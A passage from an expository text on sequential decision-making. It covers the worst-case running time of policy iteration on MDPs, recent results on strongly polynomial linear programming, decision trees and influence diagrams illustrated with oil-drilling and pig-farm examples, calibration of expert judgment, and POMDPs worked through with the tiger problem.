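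Graur and colleagues use action elimination as a standalone algorithm. Each round evaluates an arbitrary policy, solves the MDP approximately, and uses the result to find and delete at least one action that no optimal policy uses. This takes about $M$ rounds. If the policy is random, a round can delete more actions on average, and the expected number of rounds drops to about $N$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The reduction is large when each state has many actions.

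The table below gives running times from their paper, leaving out constant factors. Here ω is the exponent of the fastest known matrix multiplication algorithm, about 2.37, and δ is the permitted error in the values as a fraction of the largest reward.

| Method | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|
| Value iteration, approximate | $\frac{NM}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\delta}$ |
| Howard's policy iteration, exact | $\frac{N^{\omega}M + NM^2}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ |
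| Ye's method of 2005, exact | $M^4\log\frac{N}{1-\gamma}$ |
| Graur and colleagues, exact, using value iteration | $N^{\omega}M + \frac{NM^2}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ |
| Graur and colleagues, exact, randomised (also leaving out logarithms of $M$) | $(N^2M + N^{3.5})\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ |

All of these bounds depend on the discount factor γ. If γ is part of the input, a short number can make 1/(1 − γ) very large. For example, γ = 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ can be written with fifty binary digits, but it makes 1/(1 − γ) about 10¹⁵. Ye's 2005 method remains polynomial because its bound contains only the logarithm of 1/(1 − γ), which is about 35 here. But this logarithm grows with the number of digits in γ, so the method isn't strongly polynomial when γ can vary.

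### Policy iteration can take exponentially many rounds

Large values of 1/(1 − γ) can make policy iteration very slow. John Fearnley showed in 2010 that Howard's method can need exponentially many rounds to maximise average reward, and Romain Hollanders and co-authors extended this to discounted reward in 2012. Their examples depend on random transitions. Many researchers hoped that the method would be fast on *deterministic* MDPs, where every action has one certain outcome and solving the problem means finding the best route through a network. A 2012 conjecture held that the number of rounds never exceeds the number of actions.

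The evidence was consistent with this conjecture for a long time. Asadi, Chatterjee and de Raaij (2025), in *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, built examples that the algorithm solves slowly because each time it finds a slightly better loop, it loses the progress made in the rest of the network. One of their networks, with 200 states and 15,050 actions, takes 5,347 rounds, about a third of the conjectured maximum.

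Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, disproved the conjecture and settled the larger question. They constructed deterministic MDPs on which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states. These MDPs have at most two actions per state for discounted reward and at most four for average reward.

Their discounted construction makes Howard's method count in binary. The MDP contains two rings of states, each with one junction per binary digit. At each junction the policy either goes straight on (0) or takes a detour of the same length (1), so the policy's choices in each ring encode a binary number. A detour brings a reward and, two steps later, a penalty of the same size, which discounting makes count slightly less than the reward. The amounts double from each digit to the next, so a 1 in any position is worth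 more than 1s in all the lower positions together. Going round a ring is therefore worth more when its number is higher.

Adding one to the number takes five rounds of policy iteration:

1. The second ring keeps the old number. In the first ring, side branches pick out the digits that must be 0 in the next number.
2. The new number appears in the first ring. The route through this ring still leads into the second, so it collects the new rewards only once.
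3. The first ring closes into a loop, and the new number pays on every lap.
4. The junctions of the second ring switch to routes that lead into the first ring, which is now the better loop.
5. The second ring takes on the new number and becomes a separate loop again.

The counter works because each round compares actions using the values of the previous policy, so the benefit of a change appears only one round later. Extra states delay some changes so that they all happen in the right order. A counter with $d$ digits needs 118$d$ + 9 states and takes at least 5 × (2ᵈ − 2) rounds. That is 1,189 states and at least 5,110 rounds for ten digits, and 3,549 states and more than five billion rounds for thirty.

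Dantzig's rule avoids this problem because it evaluates the policy again after each change. Zhong and Ye note that on a four-digit counter it can go from 0000 through 1000, 1100 and 1110 to 1111, changing each digit only once. Ian Post and Ye proved in 2015 that Dantzig's rule is strongly polynomial on deterministic discounted MDPs, whatever the discount factor, and Zhong and Ye add a version for average reward. They describe the difference between the two methods as a "price" of anarchy, because Howard's method improves each state separately while Dantzig's rule coordinates the changes across states.

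Dantzig's rule can also take exponentially many steps when transitions are random or when there is an opponent. *A Common Exponential Lower Bound for Dantzig and Modified Simplex* (Qiao and Yao, 2026) studies deterministic games between two players with opposed interests. In a deterministic MDP, the rule makes fast progress because a profitable new loop earns its reward again on every lap. In a game, the opponent can respond by leaving the loop, which wipes out most of the gain. On one of the paper's games, which has 126 states, the rule makes exactly 2,097,130 changes. The same family of games is easy for a different algorithm, which works backwards through the parts of a game and solves it in time proportional to its size.

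### The results of November 2026

These lower bounds left open whether some other algorithm could solve every MDP in strongly polynomial time. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released papers, produced by an unreleased model, that answered this question and two related ones. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists the results as a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, a polynomial algorithm for two-player zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, and a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Experts were soon planning a seminar to study them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that the linear programming algorithm is deterministic and that the key claims have proofs in Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

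In 1998, the mathematician Steve Smale listed strongly polynomial linear programming among his problems for the next century. Sources from earlier in 2026 that call the question open, including Graur and colleagues in June and Dadush and colleagues on 20 October, are now out of date.

The result applies to MDPs through the linear program for the values, which has $N$ unknowns and $M$ inequalities. Writing the program down takes about $NM$ multiplications, to form the products of γ and the transition probabilities. After solving it, the planner finds an optimal policy by comparing the actions in each state, which takes about $NM$ more operations. For every finite MDP with a discount factor below 1, the total number of operations is therefore polynomial in $N$ and $M$, no matter how many digits γ, the rewards and the probabilities have. Ye had proved this earlier for a fixed discount factor,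 and Post and Ye for deterministic MDPs. The best average reward also has a linear program, with about twice as many unknowns and inequalities, so the result covers that criterion too.

Stochastic games needed a separate argument. In these games, each state belongs to one of two players, both players see the state, and chance can affect each move. An MDP is the special case in which one player never has a choice. In a game, the value of a state is a maximum if one player moves there and a minimum if the other does. The linear program for MDPs works because minimizing all the values together makes each one equal to a maximum. Neither minimizing nor maximizing them all together produces maxima in some states and minima in others. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists quasipolynomial algorithms for several such games among OpenAI's earlier results, as of October. The running time of a quasipolynomial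 algorithm grows roughly like $N$ to the power of some power of log $N$, so it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The November result reduces the running time to a polynomial.

Games of this kind are also relevant to robust MDPs, in which nature acts as the opponent. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that extending its linear programs to arbitrary discount factors would solve parity games, a family of two-player games without chance, in polynomial time. This once made the extension seem unachievable, but it is no longer a reason for doubt if parity games can be solved in polynomial time anyway.

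### What the Hirsch result means for policy iteration

The Hirsch conjecture, proposed by Warren Hirsch in 1957, states that any two corners of a polytope in $d$ dimensions with $n$ flat sides can be connected by a path of at most $n - d$ edges. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a counterexample that slightly exceeds this limit. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, gives the distance in it as 1.05($n - d$). The polynomial version of the conjecture, which allowed any polynomial in $n$ and $d$ as the limit, was disproved in November 2026. As a result, no version of the simplex method that moves along edges can run in polynomial time on every linear program, because on some polytopes even the shortest path is too long.

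MDPs don't have this problem. If every state has some chance of being the starting state, a planner can get from any policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, which takes at most $N$ edges. A short path to the optimum therefore always exists, and the examples where policy iteration takes exponentially many steps show only that particular rules for choosing the next step can fail to find it.

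Natura (2026), in *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial*, proved that a strongly polynomial number of steps is enough for general linear programs if the steps can leave the edges and follow a larger set of directions, some of which pass through the interior. Another popular approach follows a smooth curve through the interior towards the optimum. Dadush and colleagues report that on some families of linear programs, no method that stays close to this curve can be strongly polynomial. Together with the Hirsch result, this means that a strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs can't simply walk along the edges of the given polytope or follow this curve.

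### Worst cases and ordinary problems

These results are no reason to avoid policy iteration. Asadi and colleagues' 2025 paper cites experiments in which Howard's method did well against its competitors, and the exponential examples are very unlike practical problems. In Zhong and Ye's ten-digit counter, the discount factor differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁷¹⁵, which is closer to 1 than anyone has reason to set it. At γ = 0.9 or 0.99, Ye's bound guarantees a polynomial number of rounds. Policy iteration usually needs far fewer rounds than the bound allows, as it did in the machine example.

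The Hirsch counterexamples are even more remote from practice. Sophie Huiberts, who studies the simplex method, points out that the smallest of them has about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions. She also objects that practical simplex programs don't move exactly from corner to corner. For example, they make small changes to the limits or costs. Her research shows that a simplex method with such changes to the limits runs in polynomial time.

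Small random errors in the input offer a more general explanation of why bad cases seldom appear. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved in 2001 that the simplex method runs in polynomial time on average when the input contains such errors. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) defends this assumption on the grounds that real measurements are never exact. Results for policy iteration are mixed. Asadi and colleagues report that small random changes make deterministic problems easy, but that some problems with random transitions and average reward stay hard for Howard's method even after such changes.

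In practice, the choice between the methods depends mostly on how much computation each step takes. In a problem with 1,000 states and ten actions in each, where any state can follow any other, one update of value iteration takes about 10 million multiplications. One round of policy iteration takes about 340 million, mostly to solve 1,000 equations by ordinary elimination. At γ = 0.9, value iteration reduces its error by a factor of 1,000 in 66 updates, or 660 million multiplications, which is less than two rounds of policy iteration. At γ = 0.99, it needs 688 updates, or about 6.9 billion multiplications. If policy iteration finishes in ten rounds, it takes about half as many and gives an exact answer. Linear programming is usually attractive for other reasons, such as the ease of adding constraints on the visit counts.

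All of these running times are polynomial in the number of states, which helps only when there are few enough states to list. Adding ten yes-or-no facts to the office robot's world multiplies the number of states by 1,024. If an algorithm's running time grows with the cube of $N$, this multiplies its running time by about a billion.

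## Decision trees, influence diagrams and the value of information

Decision analysts usually have to produce the states, probabilities and rewards that the solution methods above take as given. They first list the choices, the uncertain events and the order in which the decision-maker will learn things. They then elicit probabilities from experts and utilities from the decision-maker, solve the model, and check whether plausible changes to the numbers would change the choice.

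### Whether to drill

A landowner is deciding whether to drill for oil. A dry well costs 100, a successful one earns 400 after all expenses, and the probability of oil is 0.3. For now, the owner cares only about expected profit.

A *decision tree* for this problem starts with a decision node, where the owner chooses whether to drill, followed by a chance node, whose branches are the possible outcomes (oil or dry). Each path through the tree is one possible course of events, with its payoff at the end. The analyst works back from the ends, replacing each chance node with the probability-weighted average of its branches and each decision node with the value of its best branch. Howard Raiffa called this "averaging out and folding back", and Shenoy's *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams* (2009) identifies it with the backward recursion of dynamic programming. Drilling is worth 0.3 × 400 − 0.7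 × 100 = 50, so the owner should drill.

Suppose a clairvoyant could tell the owner in advance whether there is oil. The chance node then comes before the decision, and the owner drills only when there is oil, for an expected value of 0.3 × 400 = 120. The *value of perfect information* is the difference, 120 − 50 = 70, which is the most that any survey of the ground could be worth.

Suppose an imperfect seismic test detects oil 90% of the time when it is there and reports dry ground 80% of the time when it is not. The owner sees the result before learning whether there is oil, so the tree needs the probability of oil given each result, which can be calculated with Bayes' theorem. With a prior probability of oil of 0.3, a positive result has probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and the probability of oil given a positive result is 0.27/0.41 ≈ 0.66.

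| Test result | Probability | Chance of oil | Drill | Don't drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.41 | 0.66 | 229 | 0 |
| Negative | 0.59 | 0.05 | −75 | 0 |

The owner should drill only after a positive result. This plan is worth 0.41 × 229.3 = 94, so the test is worth 94 − 50 = 44. All of this gain comes from negative results, because only they change the owner's action. They prevent a dry well with probability 0.56 and make the owner miss oil with probability 0.03, which on average saves 56 and costs 12, respectively.

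### How far the numbers can move

The probability of 0.3 is a judgment, so the analyst varies it. If the probability of oil is $p$, drilling is worth $500p - 100$, which is positive whenever $p$ is above 0.2. Two geologists who put the chance at 0.25 and 0.5 would both advise drilling, while a third who puts it at 0.15 would advise against it.

The value of information also depends on $p$. It is highest at $p$ = 0.2, where the owner is indifferent about drilling. Perfect information is worth 80 there and the test is worth 56. The test is worthless if $p$ is below about 0.05, because the owner would not drill even after a positive result, or above 2/3, because the owner would drill even after a negative one. An analyst can use the same calculation to decide which inputs to refine. An uncertain number that couldn't change the choice isn't worth refining, even if the current estimate is poor.

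### Influence diagrams

Shenoy notes that a problem with $n$ binary variables has $2^n$ scenarios, so a decision tree for fifty variables needs about $10^{15}$ paths. The analyst must also apply Bayes' theorem before drawing the tree, so a tree mixes the description of a problem with its solution.

Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced a more compact picture, the *influence diagram*, in a paper that the textbook appendix *Influence Diagrams* dates to 1980. It has one node for each uncertain quantity, each decision and each component of the decision-maker's value. The meaning of an arrow depends on where it ends:

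- An arrow into an uncertain quantity means that its probabilities may depend on the node at the other end.
- An arrow into a decision means that the decision-maker knows that quantity when choosing.
- An arrow into a value node means that the value depends on that quantity.

The drilling diagram has four nodes. Arrows run from Oil to Test result, from Test result to Drill, and from both Oil and Drill to Profit. The analyst can enter the test's accuracy as the seismologist states it.

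In an influence diagram, the value of information is the change in the best plan's value when one arrow is added or deleted. The best plan is worth 50 without the arrow from Test result to Drill, 94 with it, and 120 with a further arrow from Oil to Drill.

This doesn't work for quantities that the decision affects. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, gives the example of a patient choosing a treatment. An arrow from recovery to treatment would close a loop, and it makes no sense to know whether the treatment worked before choosing it. The analyst can instead separate the uncertain part from the part under control. If the cost of drilling is uncertain, the analyst adds a node for what the owner would pay if they drilled. The decision does not affect that amount, so the owner can ask what knowing it would be worth.

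Leaving an arrow out of an influence diagram is also a claim about the world, and a wrong claim can be expensive. Shachter recounts that the accepted model of bidding for contracts, published in 1956, rested on the false assumption that bidders who know their own bid can learn nothing about the contract's value from competitors' bids. In fact, winning an auction suggests that the other bidders valued the contract less, so the winner has probably overestimated it. Oil companies lost many millions of dollars on leases in the Gulf of Mexico before three analysts discovered the mistake in 1971. The assumption had been hard to see in the mathematics, but a diagram shows it as a missing arrow that anyone can question.

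### Solving a diagram by removing nodes

Analysts at first converted influence diagrams into trees to solve them. Ross Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986) gave an algorithm that works on the diagram directly. It assumes *no forgetting*: at each decision, the decision-maker remembers all earlier decisions and everything known when making them. The algorithm removes one node at a time until only a value is left. For the well, it takes four steps:

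1. Profit depends on Oil, which the owner can't see when deciding, so Oil must go before Drill. But Oil also has an arrow to Test result. Bayes' theorem reverses this arrow and gives the probabilities in the table above.
2. Averaging over Oil removes it. Profit now depends only on the test result and the decision, and its values are 229, −75 and 0.
3. Taking the better action for each result removes Drill. The algorithm records the policy, which is to drill after a positive result.
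4. Averaging over Test result removes it and leaves 94.

Node removal uses nearly the same arithmetic as the tree method, but it saves operations by handling only a few variables at a time. In Shenoy's example, a disease causes an internal condition, which causes a symptom, and a doctor who sees only the symptom must decide whether to treat. The tree method requires the joint probabilities of all three and takes 59 arithmetic operations, while node removal takes 49.

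### An MDP as a diagram

To draw an MDP as an influence diagram, the analyst draws a state, action and reward node for each period. Arrows run from each state to that period's action, and from the state and action to that period's reward and the next state. The no-forgetting assumption adds arrows from all earlier states and actions to every decision. Shachter points out that the Markov assumption lets the decision maker ignore these extra arrows.

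Removing nodes from this diagram, starting with the last period, reproduces Bellman's recursion, because removing an action node means maximizing over actions and removing a state node means averaging over states. The rewards must stay in separate nodes instead of being combined into one total. Tatman and Shachter extended influence diagrams to allow this in *Dynamic programming and influence diagrams* (1990).

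The tree for the ageing machine doubles in size every period because it uses separate nodes for the same state when different histories lead to it. After ten periods, 512 of its nodes represent a Good machine, and a plain tree repeats the same subtree after each one. An MDP merges these copies into a single state. Analysts also merge identical branches in trees, which Shenoy calls coalescence, but they must notice the repetition and arrange the variables so that it appears.

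If the machine's owner judged a plan by the logarithm of final wealth, an MDP would have to include wealth in the state, whereas a decision tree could stay the same because each end point has its own utility. Trees also suit problems in which earlier choices determine which later choices are available.

### When the decision-maker keeps no records

If the decision-maker can't see the state, past observations matter and the number of possible histories grows. Lauritzen and Nilsson's *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* uses an invented pig farm as an example. After four months, a healthy pig sells for 1,000 Danish kroner and a sick one for 300. In each of the first three months, a vet tests the pig for a disease, and the breeder may pay 100 kroner for an injection. The test detects the disease in 80% of sick pigs and clears 90% of healthy ones. The injection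 raises a sick pig's monthly chance of recovery from 10% to 50% and lowers a healthy pig's risk of infection from 20% to 10%.

A breeder with full records can base the third decision on three test results and two earlier treatments, which makes 32 combinations. By a twelfth month there would be over eight million. A *limited-memory influence diagram* avoids this growth by dropping the no-forgetting assumption. The arrows into a decision then show everything the decision-maker knows at that point, which here is only the current test result.

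| Strategy | Expected value (kroner) |
|---|---|
| Treat every month | 586 |
| Never treat | 669 |
| Treat after every positive test | 718 |
| Treat once, in the third month, without testing | 721 |
| Best strategy using only the current test | 727 |
| Best strategy using full records | 729 |

The best plan without tests is a single injection in the third month, with an expected value of 721 kroner. That figure isn't in Lauritzen and Nilsson's paper but follows from their numbers. The three tests together therefore add only 8 kroner, and a breeder who keeps no records can still gain 6 of those. Comparing the tests with never treating would overstate their value, putting it at about 60 kroner.

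Lauritzen and Nilsson find the strategy worth 727 by improving one decision at a time while holding the others fixed. Starting from random treatment, the expected value rises from 644 to 667, 690 and then 727. The method resembles policy iteration but has a weaker guarantee, since it stops when no change to a single decision helps. Suppose two people who can't communicate want to meet at one of two cafés, and meeting is worth 1 at the first and 2 at the second. If both plan to go to the first, neither can do better by switching alone, so the method stops there. The same diagrams describe teams like this, whose members each know only part of the history.

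In some influence diagrams, called *soluble*, the decisions can be ordered so that each has a best rule that doesn't depend on the rules for decisions not yet settled. Optimizing the decisions one at a time in that order finds the best strategy overall. For these diagrams, *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) shows how to tell from the arrows alone whether an observation could ever be worth having. Finding the best strategy is much harder in general. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) proves that the problem is NP-hard even when the graph is close to a tree and each variable has few values, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve all such cases exactly unless P = NP. An efficient algorithm can, however, get as close to the optimum in these cases as the user wants.

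### Where the probabilities come from

Researchers can test the experts who supply an analyst's probabilities by asking them about quantities whose true values are known or soon will be. For each quantity, the experts commonly give three numbers: a middle estimate, a low value that the true value should fall below 5% of the time, and a high value that it should exceed 5% of the time. The true value should then fall between the low and high values 90% of the time.

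Experts' 90% ranges usually contain the true value less than 90% of the time. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) examined 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts in 49 studies. The true values clustered at the extremes of the experts' distributions, which is a sign of overconfidence. In one study, 20 experts on ice sheets answered 16 questions each. The true value lay outside the expert's 90% range in about 128 of the 320 answers, where 32 would be expected. The experts also tended to go wrong on the same questions. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the truth fell, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. Adding more experts to a panel like this one would not have removed the shared errors.

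Experts still do better than laypeople. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* asked for 75% ranges on four outcomes, so a well-calibrated person's ranges would contain three of the true values on average. The 93 experts' ranges contained an average of 1.82, and the 1,459 laypeople's contained 0.49. Four outcomes of one unprecedented epidemic are a narrow test, but the gap between the groups is large.

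The method used to combine several experts' estimates also affects accuracy. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Mixing the two distributions keeps both possibilities. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared the methods on an almost identical set of data. The typical error from averaging the experts' middle estimates was 1.46 times the error from taking the median of an equal mixture, and 1.65 times the error from a mixture that gave more weight to experts who had done well on the test questions. For example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella. The average of their middle estimates was 533, while the medians of both mixtures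 were close to the true answer of 200.

Cooke and colleagues checked whether performance weighting was simply fitting the test questions by setting the weights on 80% of the questions and scoring the results on the rest. Performance weighting scored better than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. It did so because its distributions were narrower, and its calibration was slightly worse. Cooke developed the weighting method and co-wrote both of these analyses, so tests by other groups would be useful.

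The weights given to experts' estimates can change a decision. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants estimated the risk that frail patients would die within 30 days. Only two, both surgeons in training, counted as well calibrated on 14 test questions, and performance weighting gave them a combined 93% of the weight. Across the cases described, the estimated risks ran from 20.7% to 62.7% with equal weights and from 11.9% to 50.8% with performance weights. An analyst would want to know whether the preferred treatment is the same under both.

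Calibration is only part of what makes a forecast useful. Nane and Cooke imagine two weather forecasters who use the same ten probabilities of rain, from 5% to 95%, each on 100 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days with a forecast below 50% and on 99% of the others. The second gets a much better Brier score, a standard measure based on squared errors, and Nane and Cooke treat this as a defect of the score. But the second is far more valuable to someone who knows the forecasters' records, because those forecasts separate wet days from dry ones almost perfectly. If the second forecaster assessed oil wells with the same pattern of errors, an owner who took a forecast of 45% at face value would drill and lose 95 on average. An owner who had seen the record would conclude that the well was almost certainly dry.

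### Where the utilities come from

Analysts infer utilities from choices, because there are no true values to check them against. Suppose the landowner has 150 in savings, and drilling would leave 550 after a strike and 50 after a dry well. The analyst asks what chance of ending with 550 instead of 50 would be as good as a certain 150. An owner who cares only about expected money would answer 20%, the break-even probability found earlier. A more cautious owner might answer 46%, which is the answer implied by a utility equal to the logarithm of wealth.

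This owner should not drill at a 30% chance of oil but should drill after a positive test, which raises the chance to 66%. The test is still useful, but now because a positive result changes the decision. With logarithmic utility, the owner would pay up to about 23 for it, roughly half what it is worth to the first owner.

Most decisions involve more than money, and the number of combinations an analyst must ask about grows quickly. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes using causal knowledge to reduce that number. Suppose an antibiotic matters to a patient only because it may relieve symptoms and may cause an adverse reaction. Once the analyst has specified whether the relief and the reaction occur, a risk factor for the reaction should make no further difference to the value of taking the drug, so the analyst doesn't need to ask about it. The rule requires the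 diagram to include every effect that the quantities have in common. For example, a patient may value orange juice and a medicine independently until a doctor explains that together they cause a nasty side effect. The analyst must then add the side effect to the diagram and ask again.

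## Planning when the state cannot be seen

The pig breeder with full records doesn't need to distinguish between the millions of possible combinations of test results and treatments, because a single number, the probability that the pig is sick, contains all the information they provide about its present health. In *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations*, Boutilier and Poole describe this as the advantage over influence diagrams, whose policies grow exponentially with the horizon.

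A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is an MDP in which the decision-maker never sees the state directly. It adds a set of possible observations and an observation function $O(o \mid s', a)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The aim is still to maximize the expected total of discounted rewards. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* traces the model to work by Karl Åström in 1965 and Edward Sondik in 1971.

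### From histories to beliefs

The *belief state* $b$ gives the probability $b(s)$ of each hidden state $s$, given all actions and observations so far. To update it after each action and observation, the decision-maker predicts how the state has changed, then corrects the prediction with Bayes' theorem.

Suppose the breeder believes that the pig is sick with probability 0.47 and gives no injection. Over the next month, a sick pig stays sick with probability 0.9 and a healthy one falls ill with probability 0.2, so the prediction is 0.47 × 0.9 + 0.53 × 0.2 = 0.53. The next test is negative. Sick pigs test negative 20% of the time and healthy ones 90% of the time, so the new belief is

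$$\frac{0.53 \times 0.2}{0.53 \times 0.2 + 0.47 \times 0.9} = 0.20.$$

With an injection, the prediction before the test would have been 0.29 instead of 0.53. The general formula combines the same two steps:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a) \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b, a)}$$

The sum is the predicted probability of each state $s'$, and $O(o \mid s', a)$ weights it by how likely the observation is in that state. The denominator, the overall probability of the observation, makes the new beliefs add up to 1. For linear systems with normally distributed noise, the Kalman filter does this calculation with a few matrix operations.

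The new belief depends only on the old belief, the action and the observation. Beliefs therefore meet the Markov assumption, and the POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP whose states are probability distributions. The decision-maker always knows which of these states it is in. Writing $b_{a,o}$ for the belief that follows action $a$ and observation $o$, the Bellman equation is

$$V(b) = \max_a \Big\{ \sum_s b(s)\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b, a)\, V(b_{a,o}) \Big\}.$$

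The first term seems to reward the decision-maker for merely believing that things are going well. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) argue in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that this is harmless if the model is correct, because the beliefs then match the true frequencies of the states. If the model is wrong, the planner can expect rewards that never arrive.

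Powell treats a belief as part of the state, like the estimate in the flu campaign. The hidden part can include unknown numbers in the model, such as the accuracy of the pig test. But the new MDP is much larger than the old one. A belief about the office robot's 400 states consists of 399 independent probabilities, each a continuous value between 0 and 1, so a planner can't list the beliefs in a table.

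### The tiger problem

The standard small example, which Kaelbling and colleagues work through in detail, has two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The player gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. The player can also listen, which deducts 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After the player opens a door, the tiger moves behind one of the two doors at random and the game continues.

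Sounds from opposite sides cancel out, so the belief depends only on how many more sounds have come from one side than from the other.

| Lead of one side | Probability that the tiger is there | Expected reward for opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

After one sound, opening a door still loses on average, because a 15% risk of losing 100 outweighs an 85% chance of winning 10. The best long-run policy is to listen until one side has been heard two more times than the other. At γ = 0.95, this policy is worth 19.4 to a player who starts with no information, while waiting for a lead of three is worth only 16.3. If the game ended with the first door, waiting for a lead of three would be worth 3.8 and stopping at two would be worth 3.3, but in the repeated game the extra listening also delays every later reward.

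The policy also changes near the end of the game. With two actions left, opening a door first is never better than listening first. Opening a door moves the tiger, so the player has no information for the last action, whereas a player who listens first can still open a door with the last action.

A player who follows the long-run policy doesn't have to calculate any probabilities and only needs to remember the current lead, which takes one of five values. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the memory needed depends on how accurate the observations are. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the player must wait for a lead of five.

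Listening is an ordinary action in this model, with a negative reward and a probability for each result. The Bellman equation already includes the value of the better decisions that listening makes possible, so a planner doesn't calculate the value of information separately.

### Why the value function consists of flat pieces

Let $b$ be the probability that the tiger is on the left, and suppose the player has one action left. Opening the right-hand door is worth $10b - 100(1-b) = 110b - 100$, opening the left-hand door is worth $10 - 110b$, and listening is worth −1. Plotted against $b$, these values are three straight lines. The value function is the highest line at each point, so the player should listen when $b$ is between 0.1 and 0.9.

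The value of a longer plan is also a linear function of the belief. A plan for several steps gives a first action and then, for each possible observation, a plan for the remaining steps. Its expected reward in each hidden state is fixed, and its value at a belief is the average of these rewards weighted by the belief. With two actions left, one of three plans is best at each belief in half of the range, and their mirror images are best in the other half.

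| Plan | Value if the tiger is on the left | Value if it is on the right | Best when $b$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen twice | −2 | −2 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| Listen, then open the right-hand door if the sound came from the left, otherwise listen again | 7.35 | −16.85 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| Listen, then open the right-hand door in any case | 9 | −101 | above 0.98 |

A finite set of actions and observations allows only finitely many plans of a given length. Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik used this in 1973 to show that the finite-horizon value function is the upper surface of finitely many linear functions. These functions are lines when there are two hidden states and planes when there are three. The surface is lowest where the player is unsure and rises as the player's belief nears certainty, because a player who knows more can choose better.

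Most plans are not the best at any belief. The tiger problem has 14,348,907 four-step plans, but a set of five includes a best plan for every belief. The difficulty is finding these five without examining the others. One method builds longer plans only from the useful shorter ones and uses linear programs to delete those that are not best at any belief. With $A$ actions, $Z$ observations and $n$ useful plans for the later steps, this creates $A n^Z$ candidates, because any of the $n$ plans can follow each observation.

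Kaelbling and colleagues' *witness algorithm* avoids creating all of these candidates. It looks for a belief at which changing one branch of a known plan would beat every plan found so far. It adds the best plan for that belief and repeats the search until no such belief remains. In experiments it was faster than earlier methods, but the number of useful plans can itself grow exponentially.

### How hard the exact problem is

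Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete. The problem is to decide whether any policy reaches a given expected reward within a given number of steps, no greater than the number of states. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would give one for every problem in PSPACE, which includes all of NP. If the decision-maker can see the state, working backwards from the last step solves the problem in polynomial time.

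Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that the infinite-horizon problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy's value exceeds a given threshold. This holds for discounted, undiscounted and average reward. Their proof builds on an earlier result about machines that read a string of letters and change state at random after each letter: no algorithm can always tell whether some string makes such a machine accept with more than a given probability. A POMDP with uninformative observations can simulate one of these machines, with actions in place of letters.

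A planner can approximate the discounted value to any desired accuracy despite undecidability. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a long enough finite horizon always suffices. In the tiger problem at γ = 0.95, everything after step $k$ changes the value by at most $0.95^k \times 200$, so 149 steps give the value to within 0.1. The threshold question is harder because the value may equal the threshold exactly. In that case, approximations can get ever closer to the threshold without showing whether the value is above, below or equal to it.

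Average reward has no discount factor to make the distant future negligible. *Robustness of Solutions in Game Theory* (Saona Urmeneta, 2025) includes a proof, with Krishnendu Chatterjee and Bruno Ziliotto, that policies with finite memory can come arbitrarily close to the best average. The undecidability results imply that no formula based on the numbers in the problem can limit how much memory this takes. A program that tested policies with more and more memory would therefore approach the best average from below, but in general there would be no way to determine when to stop.

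Saona Urmeneta's thesis also lists two results from 2024 on restricted problems, which are easier. One shows that approximation is decidable for problems without observations if they are *ergodic*, meaning that the effect of the starting state fades over time. The other shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether policies with a small memory can reach a goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

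### Planning only for beliefs that can occur

These are worst cases, and in many problems a decision-maker who starts from a known belief reaches only a small part of the belief space. In the tiger problem, a player who starts at 0.5 and follows the best policy only ever holds the beliefs 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97, and so never needs a plan that is best only at 0.7.

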